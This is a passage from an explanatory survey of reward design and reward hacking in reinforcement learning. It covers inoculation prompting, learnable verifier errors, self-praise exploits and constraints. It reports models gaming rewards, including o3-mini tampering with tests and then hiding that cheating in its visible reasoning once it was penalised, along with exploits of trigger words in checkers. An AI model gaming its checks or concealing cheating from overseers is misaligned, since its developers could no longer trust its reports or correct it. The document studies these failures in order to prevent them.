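Behaviour can also change greatly when the reward stays the same. The copies of o3 in the honesty test behaved differently because they had read different documents. Changing the instructions a model receives during training can have a similar effect.

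In *inoculation prompting*, developers tell a model during training to do something bad that they expect training to reward, such as cheating on tests. They remove the instruction when people use the model. MacDiarmid and colleagues applied this to reward hacking in November 2025. They were concerned about emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns one kind of bad behaviour also starts to behave badly in unrelated situations. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that, in the kind of reinforcement learning used for real products, inoculation prompting reduced emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75–90%.

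*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan et al., 2025) suggests why asking for a bad behaviour during training can make a model less likely to show it later. If the prompt already makes the model behave in the way that training rewards, training has less to change, so there is less pressure on the model to behave that way in general. As an invented example, suppose a reward pushes cheating up to 90% of attempts whatever the prompt. With a neutral prompt, the model never cheats at first, so training adds 90 percentage points. With a prompt that asks for cheating, the model already cheats 70% of the time, so training adds only 20 points. If half of what training adds carries over to situations without the training prompt, the model trained with the neutral prompt will later cheat 45% of the time, and the other will cheat 10% of the time.

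If this explanation is right, the more strongly a prompt brings out the bad behaviour before training, the less of that behaviour should remain after training. Developers can test this with little effort. Wichers and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, found a strong correlation of this kind in several settings.

Tan and colleagues tested inoculation prompting only in supervised fine-tuning. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites later work in which the method gave only partial protection against reward hacking in reinforcement learning. It also cites research by Riché and Warncke that attributes part of the effect to using a fixed prompt in training, whatever it says. A good control would therefore include an unrelated instruction of similar length. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) finds that models still produce the bad behaviour when someone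 explicitly asks for it.

Telling a model not to cheat seems less effective. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained models on programming tasks with a test the models could fool. Prompts that prohibited cheating delayed and reduced it but did not prevent it.

The distance between the old and new reward functions in these experiments is zero by any measure, so comparing them would give a designer no reason to expect worse or better behaviour.

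### Large changes with little effect

Many changes to rewards make little difference. In *MiniOpt*, Zhao, Di and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to turn descriptions of planning problems, such as how to allocate resources, into programs that find the best solution. Most of the reward depended on whether the program ran and gave the correct answer, and they tried three versions of this part.

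| Correct answer | Wrong answer | Program fails | Average accuracy on eight tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1.5 | −2 | 59.65% |
| 2 | 0 | −1 | 59.36% |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 57.40% |

In the second version, the reward for a wrong answer rises by 1.5 points, which is large by the sup norm, but accuracy hardly changes. We would expect this from the theory, because correct answers score highest in all three versions, and a model that could always answer correctly would do so under any of them.

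Zhao and colleagues argue that the third version does worse because it gives wrong answers and failed programs the same score. That may be right, but the evidence is weak. One of the eight tests has only 18 problems and counts as much as the others, so one more correct answer on it raises the average by 0.7 points. The gap of 0.29 between the top two rows is smaller than that, and the gap of 2.25 between the top and bottom rows equals just over three such answers. Zhao and colleagues do not mention repeated runs for this comparison.

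Other parts of the training mattered at least as much as the reward. Replacing the modified training algorithm with standard GRPO lowered the average score by 3.1 points. Keeping only a reward for the final answer lowered the average by 1.7 points, but the score on one of the harder tests fell by 8.5.

Two rewards may produce models that are equally accurate but differ in tone, honesty or anything else that the tests leave out. Mentioning goblins would not lower a model's mathematics score, for example, and the sycophantic GPT-4o update did well on OpenAI's tests.

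### Random errors and learnable errors

Research on faulty automatic checks provides more evidence, because every error in a check is a change to the reward. Suppose a check accepts wrong answers with probability ρ⁺ and rejects correct ones with probability ρ⁻, at random. A correct answer earns 1 − ρ⁻ on average and a wrong one earns ρ⁺, so correct answers lead by

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻.

As long as the check accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones, its errors only shrink and shift the average reward, and the best policy stays the same. For example, if the check gives the wrong verdict 40% of the time, correct answers still earn 0.6 on average and wrong ones 0.4.

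*Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment that reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% when all the rewards were correct. When the rewards for half of the questions were reversed, which makes J zero, the model learned nothing. Llama-3.1-8B was less robust and collapsed when the rewards for only 30% of the questions were reversed, although J was still 0.4.

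Errors in a reward are far more dangerous when the model can learn to trigger them. In another experiment in the review, Egashira and colleagues trained a model on arithmetic with a check that also accepted wrong answers containing the word "python". The model's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct check. When the check instead accepted wrong answers that opened with "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. A trigger that worked only half the time did not cause this kind of damage, because using it increased the model's reward too little.

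The damage depended on how much a trigger increased the model's reward and how often the model already used it at the start. A word that appears in one response in 100 can change the average reward on the starting model's output by at most 0.01, while reversing the reward for 40% of questions changes it by 0.4. Yet Qwen lost only about 4 points from the larger change, and a single learnable error could destroy nearly all of a model's accuracy. This is the best controlled evidence that a change in reward that is small on average can have a very large effect. For the affected responses, however, the change is large, because their reward rises from 0 to 1.

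Xu cites a similar contrast with OpenAI's o3-mini. When the grader checked only whether a program passed its tests, the model learned to tamper with the tests, and attempts to cheat reached nearly 80%. With a stronger grader that penalised tampering, it did not learn to cheat. The two graders' scores should differ mainly on tampering, so comparing them before training might have shown almost no difference. In another experiment Xu describes, penalising signs of cheating in the model's visible reasoning led it to hide the cheating instead of stopping.

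Wrong answer keys fall somewhere between random noise and an error that a model can trigger at will. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) dispute the claim that models learn almost as well from wrong answers as from correct ones. They found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers Shao and colleagues had used to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B were correct, often because a problem had several valid answers or the same answer could be written in different forms.

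Zhu and Kang removed the correct answers from the answer key and trained the model again. With only wrong answers in the key, the model's accuracy on MATH-500 was 9 points lower than with correct ones, and about the same as when the reward checked only the format of the answer. When the answers were random numbers, the model ended up worse than before training. Zhu and Kang also studied real mistakes in a data set for turning questions into database queries. They checked 600 examples, found errors in 372, and corrected them. Five models were 5–12% less accurate when trained on the original examples than on the corrected ones.

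The wrong answers in the mathematics experiment came from the model itself, so it could earn more reward by repeating its existing mistakes. It could not do this if rewards were reversed at random. This difference explains much of the disagreement over whether noisy rewards do harm. Zhu and Kang's results are a good reason to check the data, but the harm they found grew gradually, from a loss of 1.5% when 10% of the answers were wrong to 9.8% when all were wrong.

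### How often does this happen?

Nobody has measured how often a small change to a language model's reward causes a large change in behaviour. The published cases are a poor guide, because companies investigate changes users complain about, and researchers often choose errors they expect to be harmful or harmless.

OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that it had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, which is the closest thing to a record of ordinary practice. Each involved new training, often with many minor adjustments, and in the same post OpenAI described withdrawing one update. This suggests that most adjustments do not cause obvious trouble. But not all the adjustments are changes to rewards, OpenAI drops some candidates before release, and the goblin case shows that a change can go unexplained for months.

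Controlled experiments do not supply the missing evidence. Most experiments on faulty checks change the reward by a full point for the responses they affect, whereas the theory of ties concerns changes that are small for every response. The length penalty is closer to such a change, but it can total as much as the main reward. Xu's modified safety reward may have been a small change of this kind, but we can't tell without measurements.

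A useful study would sample the edits that developers make in ordinary work, measure each one on a fixed set of responses, and train several models on the reward before and after each edit. It would have to test many edits, because even if 20 chosen at random all proved harmless, the true rate of harmful ones could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. With two harmless edits, the number that Zhao and colleagues tried, it could be as high as 78%. The study would also have to test much more than accuracy, including behaviour that nobody expected to result from the edit.

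## The lessons drawn for designing and checking rewards

Developers cannot wait for such a study before editing a reward, but they can run a small version on their own edit. This is one of five lessons that researchers and engineers have drawn from the problems described so far. The others are to calculate in advance where the best policy changes, to change both the weights of a reward's parts and how those parts combine, to treat a reward as evidence of what its designers want, and to set firm limits with constraints.

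### Comparing behaviour before and after an edit

Developers can learn how an edit to the reward changes behaviour by comparing the agents trained before and after it, at least in the situations they test. They can't predict what the new agent will do from the length of the edit or the distance between the two rewards.

The developer first chooses a fixed set of situations and decides what to record in each, such as the delivery robot's route and its return. The developer then trains several agents on each version of the reward and checks whether the two groups differ by more than chance would explain.

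Before any training, the developer can score stored outputs with both the original and the edited reward, much as OpenAI did in its goblin audit. The scores show which outputs the edit favours, but not how an agent will respond to it.

The choice of what to record matters because two agents can get the same score in different ways. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), an engineer's account of training runs that went wrong, describes two equally accurate versions of a question-answering agent. One searched for information and answered from what it found, while the other ignored its search tool and answered from memory. Only the first could be expected to answer questions about facts it had not memorised. Verma therefore also measures how many searches an agent makes and whether the text it finds supports its answer.

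The set also has to be large. Verma at first chose between versions of the agent using about 36 questions from each data set, which gives a margin of error of about 16 percentage points either way. One version scored 66.7% on the small sample of trivia questions, but only 55.6% on 500. Even 500 answers are too few to find rare behaviour. If an edit causes a new behaviour in one answer in 1,000, there is a 61% chance that none of the 500 will contain it.

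Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) made a controlled comparison of this kind in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, with a reward from a larger model that judged answers against written criteria. In other runs, they added a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer had a certain feature, such as self-praise. They tried four features on each of two data sets, and the model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight cases. The following results are for one of the data sets, which trains models to follow instructions.

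| Training | Instruction-following test | Arena-Hard, a general test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 10.3 |
| Judge's score only | 33.3 | 8.5 |
| Bonus for certain words | 27.3 | 9.5 |
| Bonus for a certain format | 27.3 | 7.0 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 10.5 |

Rewarding self-praise raised the model's Arena-Hard score by 2 points but lowered its score on the instruction-following test by nearly 10. A developer who looked only at Arena-Hard would conclude that the change had improved the model. Wang and colleagues suggest that the language model that grades Arena-Hard gives higher scores to some of the same habits that the reward encouraged.

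Exploitation began anywhere between step 68 and step 478 of training, so a developer who stopped after 50 steps would have seen nothing wrong. It tended to start earlier when the rewarded feature was already common in good answers. In the instruction-following runs, good answers had slightly higher odds of containing the favoured words than bad answers did, and the model began exploiting that bonus at step 116. The odds of self-praise were only about half as high for good answers as for bad ones, and the model did not begin exploiting the bonus for it until step 478.

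Testing an agent in a fixed set of situations can only reveal changes in behaviour that someone thought to test. For example, the tests OpenAI relied on for its GPT-4o update did not measure sycophancy. Comparing behaviour under two rewards also doesn't show how close the agent is to behaving differently. The delivery robot takes the same route at step penalties of 0.010 and 0.016, although the second is only just below the value at which it changes route.

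### Calculating where the best policy switches

If the model of a task is small enough, a designer can calculate how far each number in the reward could move before the optimal policy changed. The designer first finds the optimal policy, then writes a formula, in terms of the reward's numbers, for how much better the policy's action in each situation is than each alternative. Finally, the designer finds the nearest value of each number at which one of these differences reaches zero. Checking changes to one action at a time is enough, because a policy that no such change can improve is optimal.

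For the delivery robot, let *g* be the reward for a delivery, *f* the reward for a fall, *c* the step cost and *p* the chance of a fall on the short route. The safe route takes six more steps but avoids the risk of a fall, so it is better by

*p*(*g* − *f*) − 6*c*.

With the original numbers this is 0.05 × 2 − 0.06 = 0.04. Setting it to zero and solving for one number at a time gives these ranges.

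| Number | Current value | Range in which the safe route stays best |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for a delivery | 1 | Above 0.2 |
| Reward for a fall | −1 | Below −0.2 |
| Step cost | 0.01 | Between 0 and 0.0167 |
| Chance of a fall on the short route | 5% | Above 3% |

The step cost has a lower limit of 0 because a robot that earned something for every step might never finish.

Each range holds only if the other numbers stay the same. A delivery reward of 0.7 and a fall reward of −0.4 are both well within their ranges, but together they make the short route better, by 0.605 to 0.600. A designer who plans to change several numbers should therefore put them all into the formula.

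The last row describes the building, and an error there can matter as much as an error in the reward. If the designer estimated the 5% from five falls in 100 trips, the true chance could easily be as low as 2%, which would make the short route best.

Solving a small model gives the exact best policy for that model, and this catches real mistakes, as it did with the Hungry Thirsty rewards. But the designer has to include the features of the task that affect which policy is best. A model of the boat race that left out the reappearing targets would not have predicted that the boat would circle in the lagoon.

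The trained agent may also switch behaviour at a different point, as Jueng's did when it walked into pits even though the goal was still the better destination. For anything larger than a grid, the designer needs a way to find where trained agents switch.

Training a separate agent for every setting of the reward would take a lot of computation. *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Nauman, Cygan and Abbeel, 2026) describes a way to train one agent on many settings by giving it the reward's weights as an extra input. The agent collects experience only under the ordinary weights, but the algorithm stores each part of the reward separately so that it can recalculate the total under other weights. It trains the agent on the ordinary weights about half the time, and otherwise multiplies each weight by a random factor between 0.25 and 4 and trains the agent on the recalculated reward.

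A designer could then vary the input and watch how the behaviour changes, without more training. For the delivery robot, the step cost could be varied from 0.0025 to 0.04, a range that includes the switch at 0.0167. The designer could record the fall rate at each value and look for a sudden rise.

Nauman and colleagues tested something similar in three simulated tasks, where agents had to run at different speeds, hop at different heights, or walk with different penalties for effort. Their agents scored an average of 0.58 on the altered rewards, compared with 0.26 for an agent trained on the ordinary reward alone. The method also improved performance on the ordinary reward by about 10% across 23 tasks, and each update took only about 10% longer.

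This shows that one agent can learn to respond to different rewards, but not that its behaviour switches at the same points as that of agents trained separately. The main aim was faster learning. A network's output usually changes smoothly with its input, so the network could make a sudden switch look gradual. The scores also fell as the requested reward moved further from the ordinary one, because the agent had collected no experience under the new reward. A robot that nearly always takes the safe route has little data about falls, whatever weights the algorithm uses. A designer who finds a suspected threshold this way should still train separate agents on either side of it.

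### Paying for style only when the answer is right

Moving a weight away from a threshold does not help if the agent should never have been able to make that trade at all. When a reward adds up separate parts, the agent can make up for a loss on one with a gain on another. For example, Verma wanted the question-answering agent to be correct, to base its answers on what it had found, and not to waste searches. Correctness was a score called F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one. Verma's first reward was

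F1 + style,

where style stands for a bonus for using the retrieved text, minus penalties for too many searches, repeated searches and badly formed ones.

An agent could earn the style bonus with a wrong answer, and at first this did no visible harm. At step 500, the agent gave exactly the right answer to an average of 26.8% of test questions. By step 1,000, that average had fallen to 19.9%, although the training score was still high, at about 0.50, and the bonus for using retrieved text looked excellent. Training collapsed at about step 1,302. Verma suspected that the limit on answer length was too low and doubled it, but training collapsed again at step 1,416.

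Verma then changed the formula to

F1 + F1 × σ(F1) × style, where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x).

The factor in front of style is called a gate. It is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 when F1 is 0.5, and 0.73 for a correct answer. The table shows how the gate affects two invented agents whose answers are always either completely right or completely wrong.

| Agent | Correct answers | Style score | Return under the sum | Return with the gate |
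|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 40% | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Showy | 20% | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.27 |

Gating the style bonus on correctness also helps with GRPO, where even a tiny separate bonus determines everything the model learns from a group of equally wrong answers. With the gate, all the wrong answers score 0, so the model learns nothing about style from them.

*SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter gate to train models to write formal specifications, which are precise statements of what a program does. A specification earns a score only if it passes an automatic proof that the program satisfies it. The score is for completeness, the fraction of false results that the specification rules out. Both parts are necessary. A specification that allows every result passes the proof but earns nothing for completeness. If completeness were scored separately, a specification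 that allows no results would earn full marks for it, despite failing the proof. On a test unlike the training data, a model trained this way passed the proof 50% more often than one trained by imitation, and its completeness was 26% higher. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the gate, because the two models differ in their whole method of training.

Verma compared rewards with and without the gate, and the run without it did worse but did not collapse. The run that collapsed used F1 as its only reward, so removing the style terms altogether was not a safe alternative. Verma's tests of the separate style terms are mostly unfinished, since one ran out of memory, another paused early and a third never started. Two evaluations of the best agent, each with 500 questions per data set, gave averages of 30.8% and 23.1%. This unexplained gap of 7.7 points is larger than the 6.9-point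 fall in accuracy that led Verma to add the gate.

Small enough weights would limit the problem, although Verma claims that changing the weights only moves it elsewhere. If the style score could vary by no more than 0.05 in total, the policy with the highest total reward would give up at most 5 percentage points of accuracy for style.

Even with a gate, an agent can still gain reward by trading accuracy for style. Under Verma's formula, an agent that is right 60% of the time with a style score of 0 earns 0.60, while one that is right 40% of the time with a style score of 1 earns 0.69. If style runs from 0 to 1, the highest-scoring policy could give up as much as 42% of the accuracy it might have had. The gate also cancels the penalties on wrong answers, so an agent that is going to fail anyway can make 20 pointless searches without lowering its reward. If the penalties on a correct answer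 exceeded about 1.37, a wrong answer would score higher.

Finally, a model learns almost nothing from a reward that depends on a condition it rarely meets. If a model hardly ever gets an answer right, Verma advises developers to first train it on examples, give partial credit or start with easier questions.

### Treating the reward as evidence

Designers can only gate or penalise what they foresee. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes a way to handle what they miss. Designers write a reward with certain situations in mind and check that it works there, so the agent should treat the reward as evidence of what the designer wants, and as stronger evidence in those situations than in new ones.

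In one example, Alice builds a robot to reach a target over dirt paths and grass. Her reward favours reaching the target and discourages walking on grass. It leaves out lava, because there was none where she tested the robot. A robot that takes the reward literally will walk through lava if that is the quickest way. But a penalty for lava would not have changed the robot's behaviour in her tests, so leaving it out is no evidence that she doesn't mind lava.

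The method assumes that a designer is more likely to write a reward if it leads to good behaviour in the training environment. It describes each possible intended reward by a list of weights *w*, one for each feature such as dirt, grass or lava. The robot works out how it would behave in training under the specified reward, and counts how often it would meet each feature. Call these counts φ. The probability that *w* is what the designer wants is then

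P(*w* | specified reward, training environment) ∝ P(*w*) × e^(*k* *w*·φ) / Z(*w*).

P(*w*) is how plausible *w* seemed beforehand. The product *w*·φ is the return that the training behaviour would earn if *w* were correct, and *k* is how good the designer is at choosing rewards. Z(*w*) sums the same exponential over every reward the designer could have written, so that *w* does not become more probable just by rating all behaviour highly.

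Suppose Alice could have written only two rewards, one that sends the robot over dirt and one that sends it over grass. Let *k* be 2, and suppose she prefers one route to the other by 1 point. She will then write the right reward with probability e²/(e² + 1), or 88%. If the robot starts with no idea which route she prefers, it should be 88% sure that she prefers dirt after seeing her write the reward for dirt. Neither route crosses lava, so the lava weight has no effect on *w*·φ or Z(*w*), and the robot's beliefs about lava do not change.

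The robot still has to decide how to act on its uncertainty. Suppose a shortcut over one square of lava would gain it 0.4 points, and the robot thinks there is a 1% chance that lava is worth −10 and a 99% chance that it is worth 0. The expected penalty is only 0.1, so a robot that maximises its average reward takes the shortcut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot sample plausible reward functions and choose the path whose worst return under any of them is highest, so it avoids the lava if the sample includes the −10.

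The tests of this method used small maps with no lava in training and 5% lava afterwards. Robots that used the method walked into lava less often than robots that took the reward literally, even when the designer had given them no way to recognise lava. The method also helped when two sensors matched in training but not afterwards, when one sensor identified some squares as the target and the other identified them as grass. The robot went to a target that both sensors recognised. Both kinds of robot did worse when the reward depended on a classifier that had to label every square as dirt, grass or target, partly because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

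A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar also avoids unfamiliar things that are good, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention that theirs would pass up a giant pot of gold. The method also needs the rewards it considers to include one that matches what the designer truly wants, and in their experiments all the rewards considered were simple weighted sums.

A more serious problem is that inverse reward design assumes the specified reward works in training. Participant 25 in the Hungry Thirsty study wrote a reward under which the best policy was to stay at the water forever. The method would infer that the participant wanted this, and a larger *k* would make the robot more certain of this wrong conclusion. Although inverse reward design helps with situations the designer never considered, it can make things worse when the designer got the reward wrong for situations they did consider.

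Later work relaxes some of these limits:

- *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets the designer write a separate reward for each environment and combines them into one set of beliefs. If one environment contains lava, the reward for that environment is evidence about lava. The method assumes that the designer's mistakes in different environments are independent, but someone who underrates falls in one building will probably do so in the next.
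- *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) has the designer choose a reward from a set of options. It does not need the intended reward to be a simple weighted sum, as long as the inference remains feasible.
- *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes several ways to plan cautiously, such as comparing each situation's reward with that of a familiar reference point.
- *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) does not try to infer the intended reward. It gives the specified reward less weight where reward models and people are uncertain.

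The last of these cannot help when the raters and the reward model are all confident and wrong. For example, people who like flattery may rate a flattering answer highly, and a reward model trained on their ratings may give it the same high score.

### Limits instead of penalties

Some outcomes are bad enough that designers do not want the agent to weigh them against anything else. A penalty cannot guarantee this, because the size it needs depends on the rest of the reward. At a step cost of 0.02, the delivery robot's short route has an expected reward 0.02 higher than the safe one. The robot falls on 5% of short trips, so an extra penalty of more than 0.4 per fall makes the safe route better. At a step cost of 0.03, the extra penalty has to be more than 1.6. If a designer adds a penalty of 1 and later raises the step cost from 0.02 to 0.03, the short route becomes the better one again, and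 the robot will go back to taking it and falling on 5% of trips.

A constraint sets the limit directly. The robot could maximise its expected return subject to falling on at most 1% of trips, and this limit would hold whatever the step cost. Constrained training often adjusts the penalty automatically, raising it while the agent breaks the limit and lowering it when the agent is below the limit.

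However, the robot will use whatever the limit allows. At a step cost of 0.02, its best policy is to take the short route on one trip in five, so it falls on exactly 1% of trips. Its fall rate still jumps when the step cost passes 0.0167, but from 0 to 1% instead of to 5%.

Someone also has to choose the limit, and a small change in it can alter the robot's behaviour greatly if it crosses a threshold. Suppose the robot must take the same route on every trip, and the short route has a fall rate of 5%. A limit of 4.9% rules out the short route, while a limit of 5% allows it. Raising the limit by 0.1 percentage points would then raise the fall rate from 0 to 5%.

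Osei worked out what a constraint would guarantee for the robot that hid dirt under rugs. The specified reward went up whenever a patch of dirt disappeared from view. Osei defined a cost of 1 for each patch the robot covered and 1 for any dirt it was still carrying at the end. Every patch that disappears has been delivered to the bin, covered or carried off, so

total specified reward = patches delivered + total cost.

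If a hard limit keeps the total cost to *K* or less, the robot delivers at least the specified reward minus *K*. For example, if a robot makes four patches disappear, it must have delivered at least three under a limit of 1, but it might have delivered none under a limit of 4.

Osei's experiment subtracted a fixed penalty of 2 for each unit of cost instead of setting a hard limit. The robot trained this way delivered two of the four patches and covered none, whereas the original delivered none and covered two. The new robot also trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of each batch of its training data came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, where new experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations, deliveries fell back towards the original level. The demonstrations therefore seem to have been essential. The experiment used only one layout, which is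 not enough to show how well the method works elsewhere.

Osei's guarantee is exact because the cost covers every way of making dirt disappear without delivering it, which is easy to achieve in a world with six actions. In a real building, the robot might push dirt behind a cupboard, which would raise its reward without adding to the cost. A constraint limits only what its designers measure, and they can leave something out of a constraint as easily as out of a reward.

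### Can reward design be made to work?

The case for continuing to use rewards is that designers do not need a perfect one, as long as they can find and correct serious faults before those faults do much harm. The methods above make this easier, and some can catch faults that others miss. Solving a small model can reveal a bad trade before training, while comparing trained agents can reveal a habit that no small model would include. Most known reward hacks have done little damage, and developers have usually been able to fix the reward afterwards.

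Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, accept both of those last points but argue that they will not hold for very capable agents. Their argument concerns any fixed reward that judges an agent only by outcomes. They give the example of an agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for having few outages and passing safety simulations. If it acts at random, it will probably not get a change accepted, so the grid carries on as before, but a superhuman agent could find extreme ways to raise its reward. Marklund and colleagues argue that the highest-scoring outcome will almost always be terrible unless the reward contains an impractically large amount of information about what people want.

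Suppose, as a simplification, that a very capable agent maximising a reward chosen without any knowledge of what people want has a one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of producing an acceptable outcome. Designers who know what people want can supply *k* bits of information, each answering one yes-or-no question. This can multiply the chance by at most 2^*k*, because random guesses would get all *k* bits right one time in 2^*k*. The designers would therefore need to supply nearly 1,000 bits to make an acceptable outcome likely.

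It is easy to collect a thousand yes-or-no judgements but not a trillion, so the argument depends on how rare acceptable outcomes are among those a very capable agent would aim for. Nobody has measured this, but Marklund and colleagues prove what follows if acceptable outcomes are extremely rare.

The proof would apply to most of the methods in this section. Even a cautious agent that gives each outcome its lowest plausible reward, as in inverse reward design, maximises a fixed reward for outcomes. Marklund and colleagues see two alternatives. One is to limit the agent's capabilities, and they prove that under their conditions the right limit makes the agent useful as well as safe. The other is to judge the agent's actions instead of their outcomes, for example by training it to imitate people.

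Judging an agent's actions has drawbacks. Designers who don't know how to cure cancer can still reward an agent for curing it, but they cannot show it what to do or recognise every correct step. Rewards for particular actions can also go wrong. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian.

The best defence of reward design is that developers can watch a moderately capable agent, correct the reward and train again, adding information each time. This works as long as faults show up while the agent is still weak enough for people to correct it. In Pan and colleagues' traffic experiments, the smaller networks merged sensibly and only the larger ones learned to stop the cars trying to join, which is a reason to doubt that faults will show up that early.
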